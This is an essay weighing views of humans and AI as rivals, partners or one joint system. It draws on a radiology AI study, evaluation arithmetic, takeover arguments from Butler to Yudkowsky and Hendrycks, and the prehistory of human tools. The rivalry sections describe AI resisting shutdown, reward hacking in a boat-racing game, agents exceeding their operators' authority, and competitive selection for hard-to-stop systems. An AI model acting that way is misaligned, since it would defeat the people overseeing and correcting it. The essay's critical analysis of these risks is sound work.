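# Humans, Their Tools and AI: Rivals, Partners or One System?

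## What "humans versus machines" can mean, and what a joint system is

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between humans and machines, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An older tradition in engineering and philosophy holds that people and their tools change together, and that we should judge the person and the tool as they work together. The choice between these views affects how researchers test an AI system and which tasks a hospital or firm hands over to it. Each view combines several claims that can be true or false independently, as an ordinary medical case shows.

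A patient arrives short of breath, and a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The hospital takes a scan of several hundred cross-sectional images, and an AI program examines them first. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious spot. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey mark. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied the rollout of one such program at a large academic health system, tracking 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the program's positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

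Those percentages measure how often the radiologists and the program agreed. We can't use them to judge either one, because a rejected flag may be a false alarm that the radiologist caught or a real clot that the radiologist dismissed. Nor can we use them to judge the two together, since a doctor and a program can agree and both be wrong. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive flags and others accepted nearly all of them, so even "a radiologist using the program" covers several quite different ways of working.

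### A yardstick, a substitution or a struggle for control

Someone who hears about this hospital and thinks "humans versus machines" might mean that the program reads scans better than people do. This is the yardstick meaning, which compares a machine's score with a person's on the same test. AI research relies on it heavily. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention by which researchers consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. Among the many such comparisons in scan reading is a 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, in which AI programs alone had a sensitivity (the share of real fractures found) of 0.89, against 0.83 for unaided people. A higher score for the program is not in itself a loss for anybody, so in this meaning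 people and machines are rivals only in the sense that their scores are compared.

Or the speaker might mean that the hospital will stop employing radiologists. People can lose from this kind of substitution, though the gain goes to an employer or a customer, not to the machine. Gichoya, Nuthakki and colleagues (2018), in *Phronesis of AI in radiology*, reviewed claims of "superhuman" performance in their field at a time when, as they saw it, economists, journalists and the general public had come to believe that machines would take human jobs. Claims about performance are easily confused with claims about jobs, but a test score does not settle who gets the work. In May 2026 an intern at the robotics company Figure AI sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, 192 more than the company's humanoid robot, and finished with blisters. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*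 recounts the match to object to putting people and machines on one scale at all. A warehouse owner would probably disregard the score for a different reason, which is that the robot can keep working after the ten hours are up.

The hospital shows the reverse. Programs of this kind are accurate, and in records running to August 2024 radiologists still signed the reports. But the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the total number of scans rose by only 16%. If both figures cover the same periods, fewer radiologists were sharing the work. That may only reflect a change in the rota, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the program's causal effects to later research. Still, it shows that checking for substitution requires looking at staffing records as well as at whether a doctor still signs the report.

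The remaining meaning is a struggle over who controls what happens. In its largest form, this is the fear that AI systems will act against people's wishes and that people will be unable to stop them. On a smaller scale, the engineering psychologist Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, worried about decision aids that leave a person responsible for the outcome but only able in practice to accept or reject the machine's answer. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious, the person stops overriding it. The machine then has the authority although the person is still responsible, regardless of which would score better on a test.

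Any of these can be true while the others are false, so evidence about one meaning is weak evidence about the rest. Chess programs beat every human player, but they have not put the leading players out of work and they don't threaten anyone's authority outside the game. A cheap telephone menu can replace a receptionist while doing the job worse and without threatening anyone's control over anything. A computer worm can do almost none of the tasks that people do and takes no one's job, but people whose machines are infected still have to fight it for control of them.

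Critics of the contest framing have the same problem as its supporters. A short text from the Hoover Institution complains that public argument presents machines and humans as a binary, and argues that humans still decide how AI is used. That reply addresses control, but leaves open whether a machine outscores a person or whether an employer will prefer the machine.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the meanings are causally linked. When researchers reward systems for beating unaided people, they steer developers towards products that replace people, and widespread replacement could eventually disempower humanity. This is a serious argument, and it would explain why people so often confuse the meanings, but each step could fail. For example, a benchmark might guide research without determining what firms buy, and firms might replace many workers while people keep control of important decisions.

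### Evolving together

People often respond to talk of a contest between humans and machines by saying that humans and their tools co-evolve. In the broadest sense, this means that each changes in response to changes in the other. Biologists usually use a stricter definition. The standard citation is "When is it coevolution?", a 1980 letter in which the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed that co-evolution requires two steps. First, a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in a second population. Then the second population evolves in response to that change. By this definition, a plant that adapts to an insect has co-evolved with it only if the insect adapts in return.

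The standard for coevolution is hard to meet. Yoder (2025), in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*, points out that Janzen required change to be specific to the two populations and to run in both directions, and that later writers added the requirement that it be simultaneous. Even the famous cases take years to document. Biologists measured natural selection on milkweed's chemical defences in 2005, but didn't measure selection on the monarch butterfly's ability to cope with them until 2021. Nobody has yet measured selection on both sides for yuccas and the moths that pollinate them, a textbook partnership. Yoder would rather relax the definition and ask how species have shaped each other's evolution, but he still wants evidence that each one shaped the other.

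Writers on technology use "co-evolution" much more loosely. Tools do not reproduce, so people change by learning and designers change the tools, and the writer seldom shows that the tools changed in response to the people. The hospital case is at most a plausible candidate for co-evolution in this loose sense, and it does not meet the strict definition. The radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Over the sample period, the vendor also improved the interface and built it further into the radiologists' queue, but the timing does not show that it redesigned the interface because of anything the radiologists did. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have slipped into automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine without checking it.

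A bigger problem with using "co-evolution" as a reply is that, in the strict sense, it includes enemies. The first published use of the term, in 1958, was for a model of plants and the fungi that infect them. *Don't ask "When is it coevolution?" — ask "How is it coevolution?"* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2023), an earlier version of Yoder's essay, describes ants that guard acacia trees in return for food and shelter, which is the sort of case people have in mind when they find the idea comforting. It also describes an arms race between the rough-skinned newt and the garter snakes that eat it, in which each has shaped the other.

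Some philosophers have carried this over to technology. ANU's *Smartphones*, a news item on their work, reports the view that phones are, at least some of the time, like parasites on their users. Writing for ScienceAlert, the same researchers explain that a parasite benefits from a close relationship while its host is harmed, and they say the beneficiaries here are technology companies and their advertisers. This strains the analogy, since the phone itself gains nothing. The comparison is still a useful check on the slogan that humans co-evolve with AI, because co-evolution does not imply cooperation, which needs a further argument.

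### The person and the tool as one performer

Woods gave a more exact form to the idea of judging person and machine together, using a typical computer adviser of the 1980s. The user starts a session, the machine decides what data it needs, the user fetches the data, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Designers of such programs defined the system as the machine, and counted it effective if its solutions were usually correct. Woods proposed to define the system as the human and the machine combined, and to count it effective if the combination performed as well as possible. By his definition the design is obviously poor, because the person is left to fetch data and filter out bad answers, and nobody has asked whether people are good at filtering. Cognitive systems engineering, the field that took up this approach, treats the combination as its basic unit of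 analysis, as the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* explains.

A joint system is one or more people and the tools they work with, treated as a single performer. This definition is a choice about what to measure, and it does not require the stronger philosophical claim that a tool can form part of a person's mind. It also leaves the system's boundary open. The joint system in the hospital could be one radiologist and the program, or it could also include the queue and the doctor who ordered the scan. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about driverless cars. Engineers must test the car's driving on its own, but the car will share the road with human drivers, and human operators will monitor the fleet.

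The unit of assessment is the thing whose performance or danger someone measures. It can be the model, the person or the joint system, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that a radiologist working alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI program alone in 80%, and the radiologist using the program in 77%.

If the hospital lets the program decide without the radiologist, that is automation, and the hospital gets 80%. Augmentation means that a person does better with a machine than without it. The radiologist improves from 70% to 77% with the program, so there is augmentation of seven points. Synergy means that the joint system does better than either the human or the machine alone. There is no synergy here, because the joint system scores three points below the program's 80%.

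The distinction follows *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which cites a real experiment with the same pattern. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time.

How can a radiologist with an 80% program at hand end up at 77%? Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, supply the bookkeeping. They sort cases by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. To fill in the invented example, assume that the radiologist's errors and the program's are independent, and that when the two agree the radiologist leaves the answer alone. One set of numbers that fits is this:

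| Radiologist alone | Program alone | Final decision | Cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 56 |
| wrong | right | right | 17 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 7 |
| right | wrong | right | 4 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 |

The joint system's gains and losses come from the 38 cases in which the radiologist and the program disagree. After seeing the program's answers, the radiologist corrects 17 mistakes but abandons 10 correct answers, which gives the seven points of augmentation. The radiologist also overrules the program in 4 cases where it is wrong and 7 where it is right, which leaves the joint system three points below the program alone. To reach synergy, the radiologist must overrule the program more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If the radiologist always knew which answer to trust, the joint system would be right in 94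 cases out of 100, since both are wrong in only 6.

If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital in this example should use the AI without the radiologist. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that people who promote the potential of human-AI systems generally assume synergy, because otherwise one would use the better of the two alone. They also grant that augmentation is worth measuring where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Medicine is often such a case. So a claim that AI "helps" doctors can be true whether or not adding a doctor improves on the AI alone.

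The verdict on a joint system can also change with the measure, so seeing only one measure can mislead. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on children's abdominal X-rays, looking for a condition in which one stretch of bowel slides inside another. The radiologists found 49.7% of the real cases alone and 47.6% with the AI, while the AI alone found 81.7%, so on that measure there was not even augmentation. But specificity, the share of unaffected children correctly cleared, rose from 77.1% for the radiologists alone to 93% with the AI. That is synergy, because the AI alone scored 81.7%. The test had only three radiologists, and one of them accounted for much of the gain, so it doesn't support a general conclusion.

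Four views draw on these distinctions. The first is that advanced AI is a rival to humanity, and the second is that a person and their tools form one system. The third is that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. The fourth is a warning that people could lose their place in the systems they share with AI. These views differ on five questions: whether people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone, whether the human contribution lasts as AI improves, whether using AI strengthens or weakens its users, whether to measure the capability and risk of the model alone or of people using it, and when an AI system acts as a separate party.

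## The case that humans and advanced AI are rivals

"Darwin Among the Machines", a letter collected in Samuel Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, is an early version of this view. Butler, an English writer, sent it to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He compared the simple lever with the machinery of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* and asked where such rapid development was leading. He wrote that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity, and that in the end "we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

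Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat us kindly because they would need us to feed, repair and build them. They would need us only until they could reproduce without help, and Butler noted that people had every reason to want them to. He ended by demanding "war to the death" against all machines, adding that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines a fertile union between two steam engines). In 1865 he called its view a mistake and described machines instead as extra limbs of the human body. Later writers made much of the same argument seriously.

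In his Manchester lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he cited *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed his idea. Turing was milder in a BBC radio talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* by Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a passage from the talk in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

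The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how machines could do without human builders. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. But Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening claim and the proviso. Barrat also found an autobiographical note from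 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

The best-known image of the rivalry is the "gorilla problem", from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. In Campanella's (2024) account, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to the human line about ten million years ago. Humans developed much bigger brains, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book). Russell believes they can, but only if researchers rethink AI from the ground up.

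Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that an AI far more capable than people would end human life. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied this risk for decades. In a fight, they say, we would lose to such an AI as easily as the best chess players now lose to a computer.

### Four premises

In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, the claims come in a fixed order. AI will not stop at the human level. A superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond any human, will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Building it would therefore be lethally dangerous, though a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent the catastrophe. With the other writers' arguments added, the case for rivalry comes down to four premises:

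1. AI systems come to pursue goals without step-by-step direction.
2. Those goals differ from ours.
3. Pursuing them takes resources, or control, that people also need.
4. When the two sides conflict, the more capable side prevails.

In a passage of the essay that a blogger copied into *The Problem with Advanced AI* (2025), goal-oriented behaviour means only that an AI persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The practical argument for this premise is that a system can't reliably finish a long and complicated job unless it can plan, foresee obstacles and try something else when its first attempt fails. Companies already sell agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one, and in 2026 some agents went well beyond what their operators had authorised. These agents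 do more than answer questions, but a critic can still deny that their behaviour will extend from tasks to lasting ambitions, because an agent that spends an afternoon repairing a program and then stops is not pursuing an outcome for years against opposition.

People who see AI as a rival disagree about why its goals would differ from ours. Stuart Russell, in the New York Times (2019), holds that machines have no objectives of their own and pursue the ones we give them, so the danger is that we specify them badly. This has already happened on a small scale. Developers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding its score, and it learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can give an AI a chosen goal at all. PrometheusRoot's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises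 their account, in which developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing the code that produces its behaviour. Evolution similarly "trained" humans to reproduce, but humans invented contraception and founded monasteries. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *The problem* (2025), that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us.

That last point is weaker than it sounds. Most possible arrangements of metal don't fly, but aircraft designers don't choose arrangements at random, and AI developers don't choose goals at random either. Critics also dispute the comparison with evolution. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists an essay by Steven Byrnes against using evolution to predict how people will build AI. Developers can inspect and retrain their systems, which has no equivalent in natural selection. The best answer from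 people who hold the rivalry view is that retraining corrects only the faults that people notice, so it may teach a system to look right to its trainers. I think the case depends mostly on this premise, because if an AI's goals matched ours closely enough, its superior abilities would benefit us and the other premises would give us little to fear.

An AI need not be hostile to people to come into conflict with them over resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats Yudkowsky's remark that you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Russell's argument for conflict doesn't depend on scarce resources. A machine can't complete its objective if someone has switched it off, so almost any objective gives it a reason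 to prevent that, while people want to keep the ability to switch it off.

The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* lists some of the critics' replies, including that humans might remain useful trading partners and that, in a big universe, an AI might simply leave us alone. Trade is also Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat us kindly, but that reason holds only as long as the machines need something from us. Economists can show that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the result assumes that the stronger party can't just take what it wants. Critics can also reply that opposed interests don't always lead to a fight. States usually bargain, because war destroys part of what each side wants. But bargains fail more often when the parties misjudge each other's strength or when power is shifting fast, and both seem likely with a rapidly improving AI.

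The claim that the more capable side prevails rests on comparisons with gorillas and chess. Chess is a poor guide because the players start with equal forces and nothing outside the board matters. A grandmaster who began a slow game a queen ahead should beat any program, and humanity begins with control of the power stations, chip factories and armies. The gorilla comparison is better because it concerns control, but humans took a very long time to overtake gorillas, and gorillas could not inspect humans before letting them out. Defenders of the claim reply that humanity's head start would not last if AI systems ran the power stations or persuaded the people who do. The Lawfare reviewer considers it unsettled whether the head start would last, how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters because people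 may by then have weaker AI systems to help them.

These gaps explain why Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who expected a book with such a title to be filled with evidence, called their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Their complaint is fair when applied to the more confident versions of the argument. MIRI asserts in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* that extinction is the default outcome, which requires all four premises to hold strongly. Russell's argument requires only a serious chance that they hold, which is easier to defend and still enough to justify precautions.

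### Rivalry without malice

Many people suspect that the argument projects human competitiveness onto machines. They object that people seek status and resent their masters because evolution made them that way, and a computer has no such history.

Those who argue that humans and advanced AI are rivals base their case on conflicting goals, not resentment. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, whether or not the AI dislikes him. Russell says that the problem is not a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the idea that AIs will turn on us because we worked them hard without pay, even though that idea would support the book's case.

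This answers the usual form of the objection, but leaves open a narrower suspicion that people who see AI as a rival are imagining goals with no natural limit. Someone who wants one ball at the top of one hill needs only a few minutes and a clear path. An AI's goal would lead to a struggle with humanity only if it were open-ended, or if the AI kept gathering power to protect a modest goal from ever more remote threats. Either is possible, but neither follows from having a goal.

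The word "contest" also fits the argument less well than its promoters suggest, because people whom an AI kills as a side effect are barely in a contest with it. The publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, for example, says that the contest "wouldn't even be close".

### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a different argument for rivalry. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the fact that natural selection does not require genes. Selection applies to any population that meets three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin.

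Natural selection requires variation among the members of a population. Hendrycks expects many different AI agents rather than a single all-powerful one, because firms, armies and private users want different things. For example, one company may tell its agent to obey the law, while a less scrupulous one may tell its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it.

Later versions must also resemble earlier ones, a condition he calls retention. Developers adapt existing systems, and they reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a new one from scratch.

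Some variants must also spread faster than others, which is called differential fitness. Hendrycks thinks commercial and military competition will cause this. As an invented example, suppose half of all agents follow the strict rule and half the loose one, and in each round of development companies copy the loose agents 10% more often because those agents make more money. The loose agents are 52% of the population after one round and 87% after twenty, even though nobody set out to make AI less lawful.

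Hendrycks argues that competition also weakens human supervision. People check an agent's work carefully at first, stop checking after months without a mistake, and then give it vaguer tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire. Firms that refuse to do this lose business to competitors. Agents that are hard to switch off survive longer, as do agents that merely seem useful to their owners. Once AI systems design their successors, people lose much of their influence over how AI develops. Hendrycks calls the surviving traits "selfish", meaning that they spread the system at others' expense, whether or not it intends this.

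Natural selection has favoured kindness in ants, vampire bats and people, but Hendrycks thinks most of the causes would not make AIs kind to us. Animals return favours to those who can repay them, but AIs may have no more reason to trade favours with people than people have to trade them with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but the relatives of AIs would be other AIs, and we are more closely related to cows than to them.

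The three conditions are easy to accept, but they prove less than Hendrycks wants, because they show that selection will occur but not which traits it will favor. If customers, courts and insurers made companies copy the loose agents 10% *less* often, the same calculation shows their share falling from half the population to about 11% after twenty rounds. Hendrycks's own example is the web browser, where Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely by serving its users better. That looks more like breeding than survival in the wild, and people have bred dogs to herd sheep as well as to fight.

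Hendrycks's use of "selfish" makes his conclusion seem easier to reach than it is. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often behaves selfishly. By that standard, a combine harvester that replaces farm workers is selfish too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. To get from these examples to agents that work against humanity, Hendrycks has to show that buyers can't tell a useful system from one that only seems useful, or that what benefits the buyer harms everybody else. Both problems occur in ordinary markets, so his argument deserves attention, but regulation sometimes corrects them. Hendrycks himself says that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

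### Why the history of tools may be no guide

Those who see humans and advanced AI as rivals argue that people's long history of using powerful tools without becoming their servants offers little reassurance, because no earlier tool had the properties that matter here, such as the ability to plan. Hendrycks contrasts AI with a nuclear accident. Radiation may spread, but it isn't trying to, and it can't work out how to defeat the people containing it, as a capable AI might.

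Copying makes the difference larger. Producing a working adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of care and schooling, and that adult inherits only half of each parent's genes. An AI system can make perfect copies of itself as fast as the hardware allows. The owner of a faulty tool can normally repair it, but an AI with a goal has the reason Russell gives to prevent the repair.

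None of these properties is entirely new on its own. Computer worms copy themselves, and companies and states, which are also human creations, make plans and resist correction. People have found companies and states hard but not impossible to control, partly because both depend on people to act for them. A single system that had all of these properties and did not need people would be new. Anyone who cites the record of earlier tools as evidence must therefore argue that AI will continue to lack at least one of these properties, or that people will keep AI dependent on them.

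### Those who welcome a successor

Some writers accept that AI will replace humanity and don't regard this as a defeat. Butler described the machines as free of envy, greed and guilt, and thought people might be better off as their domestic animals. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. If he is right, the comparison with gorillas is misleading, since parents don't usually mind when their children surpass them.

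Hendrycks quotes several later versions to oppose them. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and finds grandeur in being a small part of a larger scheme. Richard Sutton, another AI researcher, has described superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". The serious idea behind these remarks is that what matters is whether minds flourish, and that it would be prejudice to care whether they are made of cells.

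One can accept that idea and still reject the conclusion. Hendrycks objects that evolution is not the same as progress, and that AIs locked in an arms race could suffer as animals do. He adds that successionists have reason to be patient on their own terms, because going slower might lose a few galaxies a year at worst, while a hasty mistake could lose the whole future. The premise about differing goals raises another difficulty. Parents can be glad to be surpassed by children who carry on something they value, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict a system with "weird, strange, alien preferences", which might carry on nothing that Moravec or Schmidhuber would recognise.

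## How tools changed human bodies, minds and societies

Our ancestors have used tools for around three million years, and people who doubt that AI must become humanity's rival often argue that those tools helped make us human instead of pushing us aside. Archaeologists, geneticists and brain researchers have found good support for parts of this story, but other parts rest on a single excavation or on fossils that fit more than one explanation. The best-documented case, that of milk, is grimmer than the usual version.

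### Stone tools before large brains

The oldest claimed tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues dated them to 700,000 years before the Oldowan, the industry of simple flaked stones that archaeologists had previously considered the first (*3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, 2015). The cores, the stones from which the makers broke flakes, weigh 3.1 kilograms on average, and the anvils weigh up to 15 kilograms (Plummer, Harmand, Finestone and colleagues, *The First Million Years of Technology*, 2025). The makers swung a core down onto a block with both hands, or steadied it on an anvil and hit it with another stone.

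Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá (2016), in *3.3-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools and Butchery Traces?*, objected that the excavators had not properly documented that the stones belonged to a layer that old. They did not rule out toolmaking at that date, but did not find the evidence compelling. The excavators replied in 2019, and Plummer and colleagues treat the matter as dealt with. However, Harmand led the dig and co-wrote that review, so it is not independent. Later digging produced more than 250 further artefacts, but the team had not yet published them when the review appeared. Lomekwi 3 also remains the only excavated site of its kind, so the date of 3.3 million years is credible but not yet secure.

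Sharp flakes alone prove little about their makers' intent, because monkeys also produce them by accident. Capuchins pound stones together to make a dust that they eat, and long-tailed macaques in Thailand crack nuts with stones. Both activities produce sharp flakes, some much like early human ones, which the monkeys ignore. The argument that the Lomekwi makers wanted sharp edges rests on their choice of larger and better stones, and on cores from which they struck several flakes in a row.

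The evidence is firmer a few hundred thousand years later. Archaeologists have found more than 300 Oldowan tools at Nyayanga in southwestern Kenya, as Metcalfe (2023) reports in *3-million-year-old stone tools found, and our ancestors likely didn’t make them*. The site is between 2.6 and 3 million years old, and the excavators favour about 2.9 million. The tool users butchered hippopotamuses and worked plants and wood. A molar of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative of ours outside the genus *Homo*, lay among 42 tools and the remains of one hippo. The nearest *Homo* fossil of similar age comes from Ethiopia, some 1,300 kilometres away. The molar makes *Paranthropus* a plausible maker of the tools, though it isn't proof.

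*Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 artefacts from Namorotukunan, also in Kenya, found in three layers about 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years old. Over that time the local floodplain dried out and lost much of its woodland. Hawks observes in *What explains the long stasis of Oldowan sites?* that the toolmakers' methods nevertheless stayed much the same. They kept striking small sharp flakes, and they chose fine-grained chalcedony more often than it occurred in the nearby gravels.

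The new finds are better evidence that these hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) had a lasting need for sharp edges than that they taught one another to make them. Braun told 404 Media, for *Advanced 2.5 Million-Year-Old Tools May Rewrite Human History*, that repeated reinvention was a reasonable explanation as long as the record was sporadic. He may be right that the new finds favour a tradition, but the layers are more than 100,000 years apart, and a method this simple could look the same if somebody rediscovered it thousands of generations later.

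Hominins made stone tools before most of the growth in brain size. The Lomekwi toolmakers lived half a million years before the earliest known *Homo*, as Hawks notes in *All the hominins made tools*. Even without Lomekwi, the finds at Nyayanga and Namorotukunan show this order, since australopith brains were about a third the size of ours. This contradicts an older account of human origins, which Scientific American summarises in *Ancient Stone Tools Force Rethinking of Human Origins*. That account held that large-brained *Homo* invented stone tools, the tools brought in meat, the meat fed a still larger brain, and the larger brain invented better tools.

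So hominins didn't need large brains to start making tools, but this doesn't show that tools enlarged the brain. Hominin bodies did not grow until about two million years ago, long after Nyayanga, and if *Paranthropus* did make tools, it still kept a small brain and died out. Perhaps tools began to shape our ancestors only once those ancestors depended on them. Plummer and colleagues distinguish occasional tool use, which brings an animal little benefit, from obligatory tool use, found today only in humans, who would die without tools.

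It is also hard to tell how far toolmaking shaped the human hand. Karakostis and colleagues (2021), in *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, reconstructed thumb muscles from fossil bones and found that an efficient, humanlike grip appeared about two million years ago. Tools came first, so toolmaking may have favoured better thumbs. But Rolian, Lieberman and Hallgrímsson (2010), in *The Coevolution of Human Hands and Feet*, argue that fingers and toes develop from much the same genetic plan, so selection for feet suited to walking could also have changed the proportions of the hand. Toolmakers would then have inherited hands already suited to toolmaking. Upright walking began long before two million years ago, so it explains the hand's proportions better than it explains the later improvement in grip.

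### Fire and cooking

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argued in *Catching Fire* (2009) that cooking shaped the human body. Heat softens food and begins to break it down, so people get more energy from it with less chewing and digestion. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, had smaller teeth than its ancestors and apparently a smaller gut. Wrangham concluded that it already ate cooked food, and that the energy it saved on digestion went to a larger brain.

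Humans now depend on cooking. When Koebnick and colleagues (1999) surveyed people in Germany on long-term raw-food diets, about 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. It is harder to show when this dependence began. There are traces of fire in Africa from as early as 1.6 million years ago, but archaeologists quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Earliest evidence for humans making fire* (2025) call the early evidence "limited and often ambiguous". It is usually heated material found near stone tools, which a bush fire could also leave behind. Early humans' smaller teeth may also have a cause other than cooking. Zink and Lieberman (2016) had volunteers chew meat and root vegetables, and found that slicing and pounding the food would have spared early humans a good deal of chewing, even without fire.

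*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports heated sediment, flint handaxes cracked by fire and two fragments of iron pyrite from a land surface about 400,000 years old at Barnham in Suffolk, England. People in later periods struck pyrite to make sparks. The pyrite is the most important evidence, because soil can burn naturally. Nick Ashton, the senior author, told Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, that the team had never seen pyrite before in over 36 years of work in the area, so somebody probably carried it there. Until this find, the oldest known evidence of making fire, as opposed to using it, was about 50,000 years old, according to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025).

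Barnham is good evidence of fire-making, but it is about 1.5 million years too late to support Wrangham's date for the first cooking. Earlier cooks could have kept natural fires alive, although a group that couldn't relight its fire would have gone back to raw food when a storm put it out. The lack of older traces is weak evidence against earlier fire-making, because Barnham alone made the known history of fire-making eight times longer. Cooking may well have helped to feed the later growth of the brain, but its part in the origin of *Homo erectus* remains a hypothesis.

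### Milk and the gene for digesting it

Drinking milk is the standard example of gene-culture co-evolution, in which a learned practice changes which genes selection favours and the genetic change then affects the practice. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase, and most people make much less lactase after childhood. Some carry a genetic variant that keeps lactase production going, and one copy is enough. In the textbook account, herders with the variant got more nourishment from milk and raised more children. Their communities then relied more on milk, which favoured the variant still more.

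Evershed, Davey Smith, Roffet-Salque and colleagues (2022) tested this story in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They mapped 9,000 years of milk use from 6,899 residues of animal fat that had soaked into pottery at 554 sites, using carbon isotopes to distinguish milk fat from the body fat of cattle, sheep and goats. They traced the variant using ancient DNA from more than 1,700 people. Farmers in most of Europe used milk from the beginning of the Neolithic, when farming arrived, but almost none of them had the variant. Its first known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and it did not become common until about 2000 BC.

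That delay looks like a fatal blow to the textbook story, but some arithmetic shows that it isn't. Evershed and colleagues use a standard formula for the spread of a favoured variant:

p = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−st))

Here p₀ is the variant's starting share of all copies of the gene, s is the advantage each copy gives, t is the number of generations, and p is the share at the end. Suppose s is 5%, so people with one copy leave 5% more descendants than people with none, and people with two copies leave 10% more. At a share of 1%, the variant's odds are 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by about 1.05. The odds are even at a share of 50%, so they must grow 99-fold to reach it. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing that by 0.05 gives 92 generations, or about 2,600 years at 28 years per generation.

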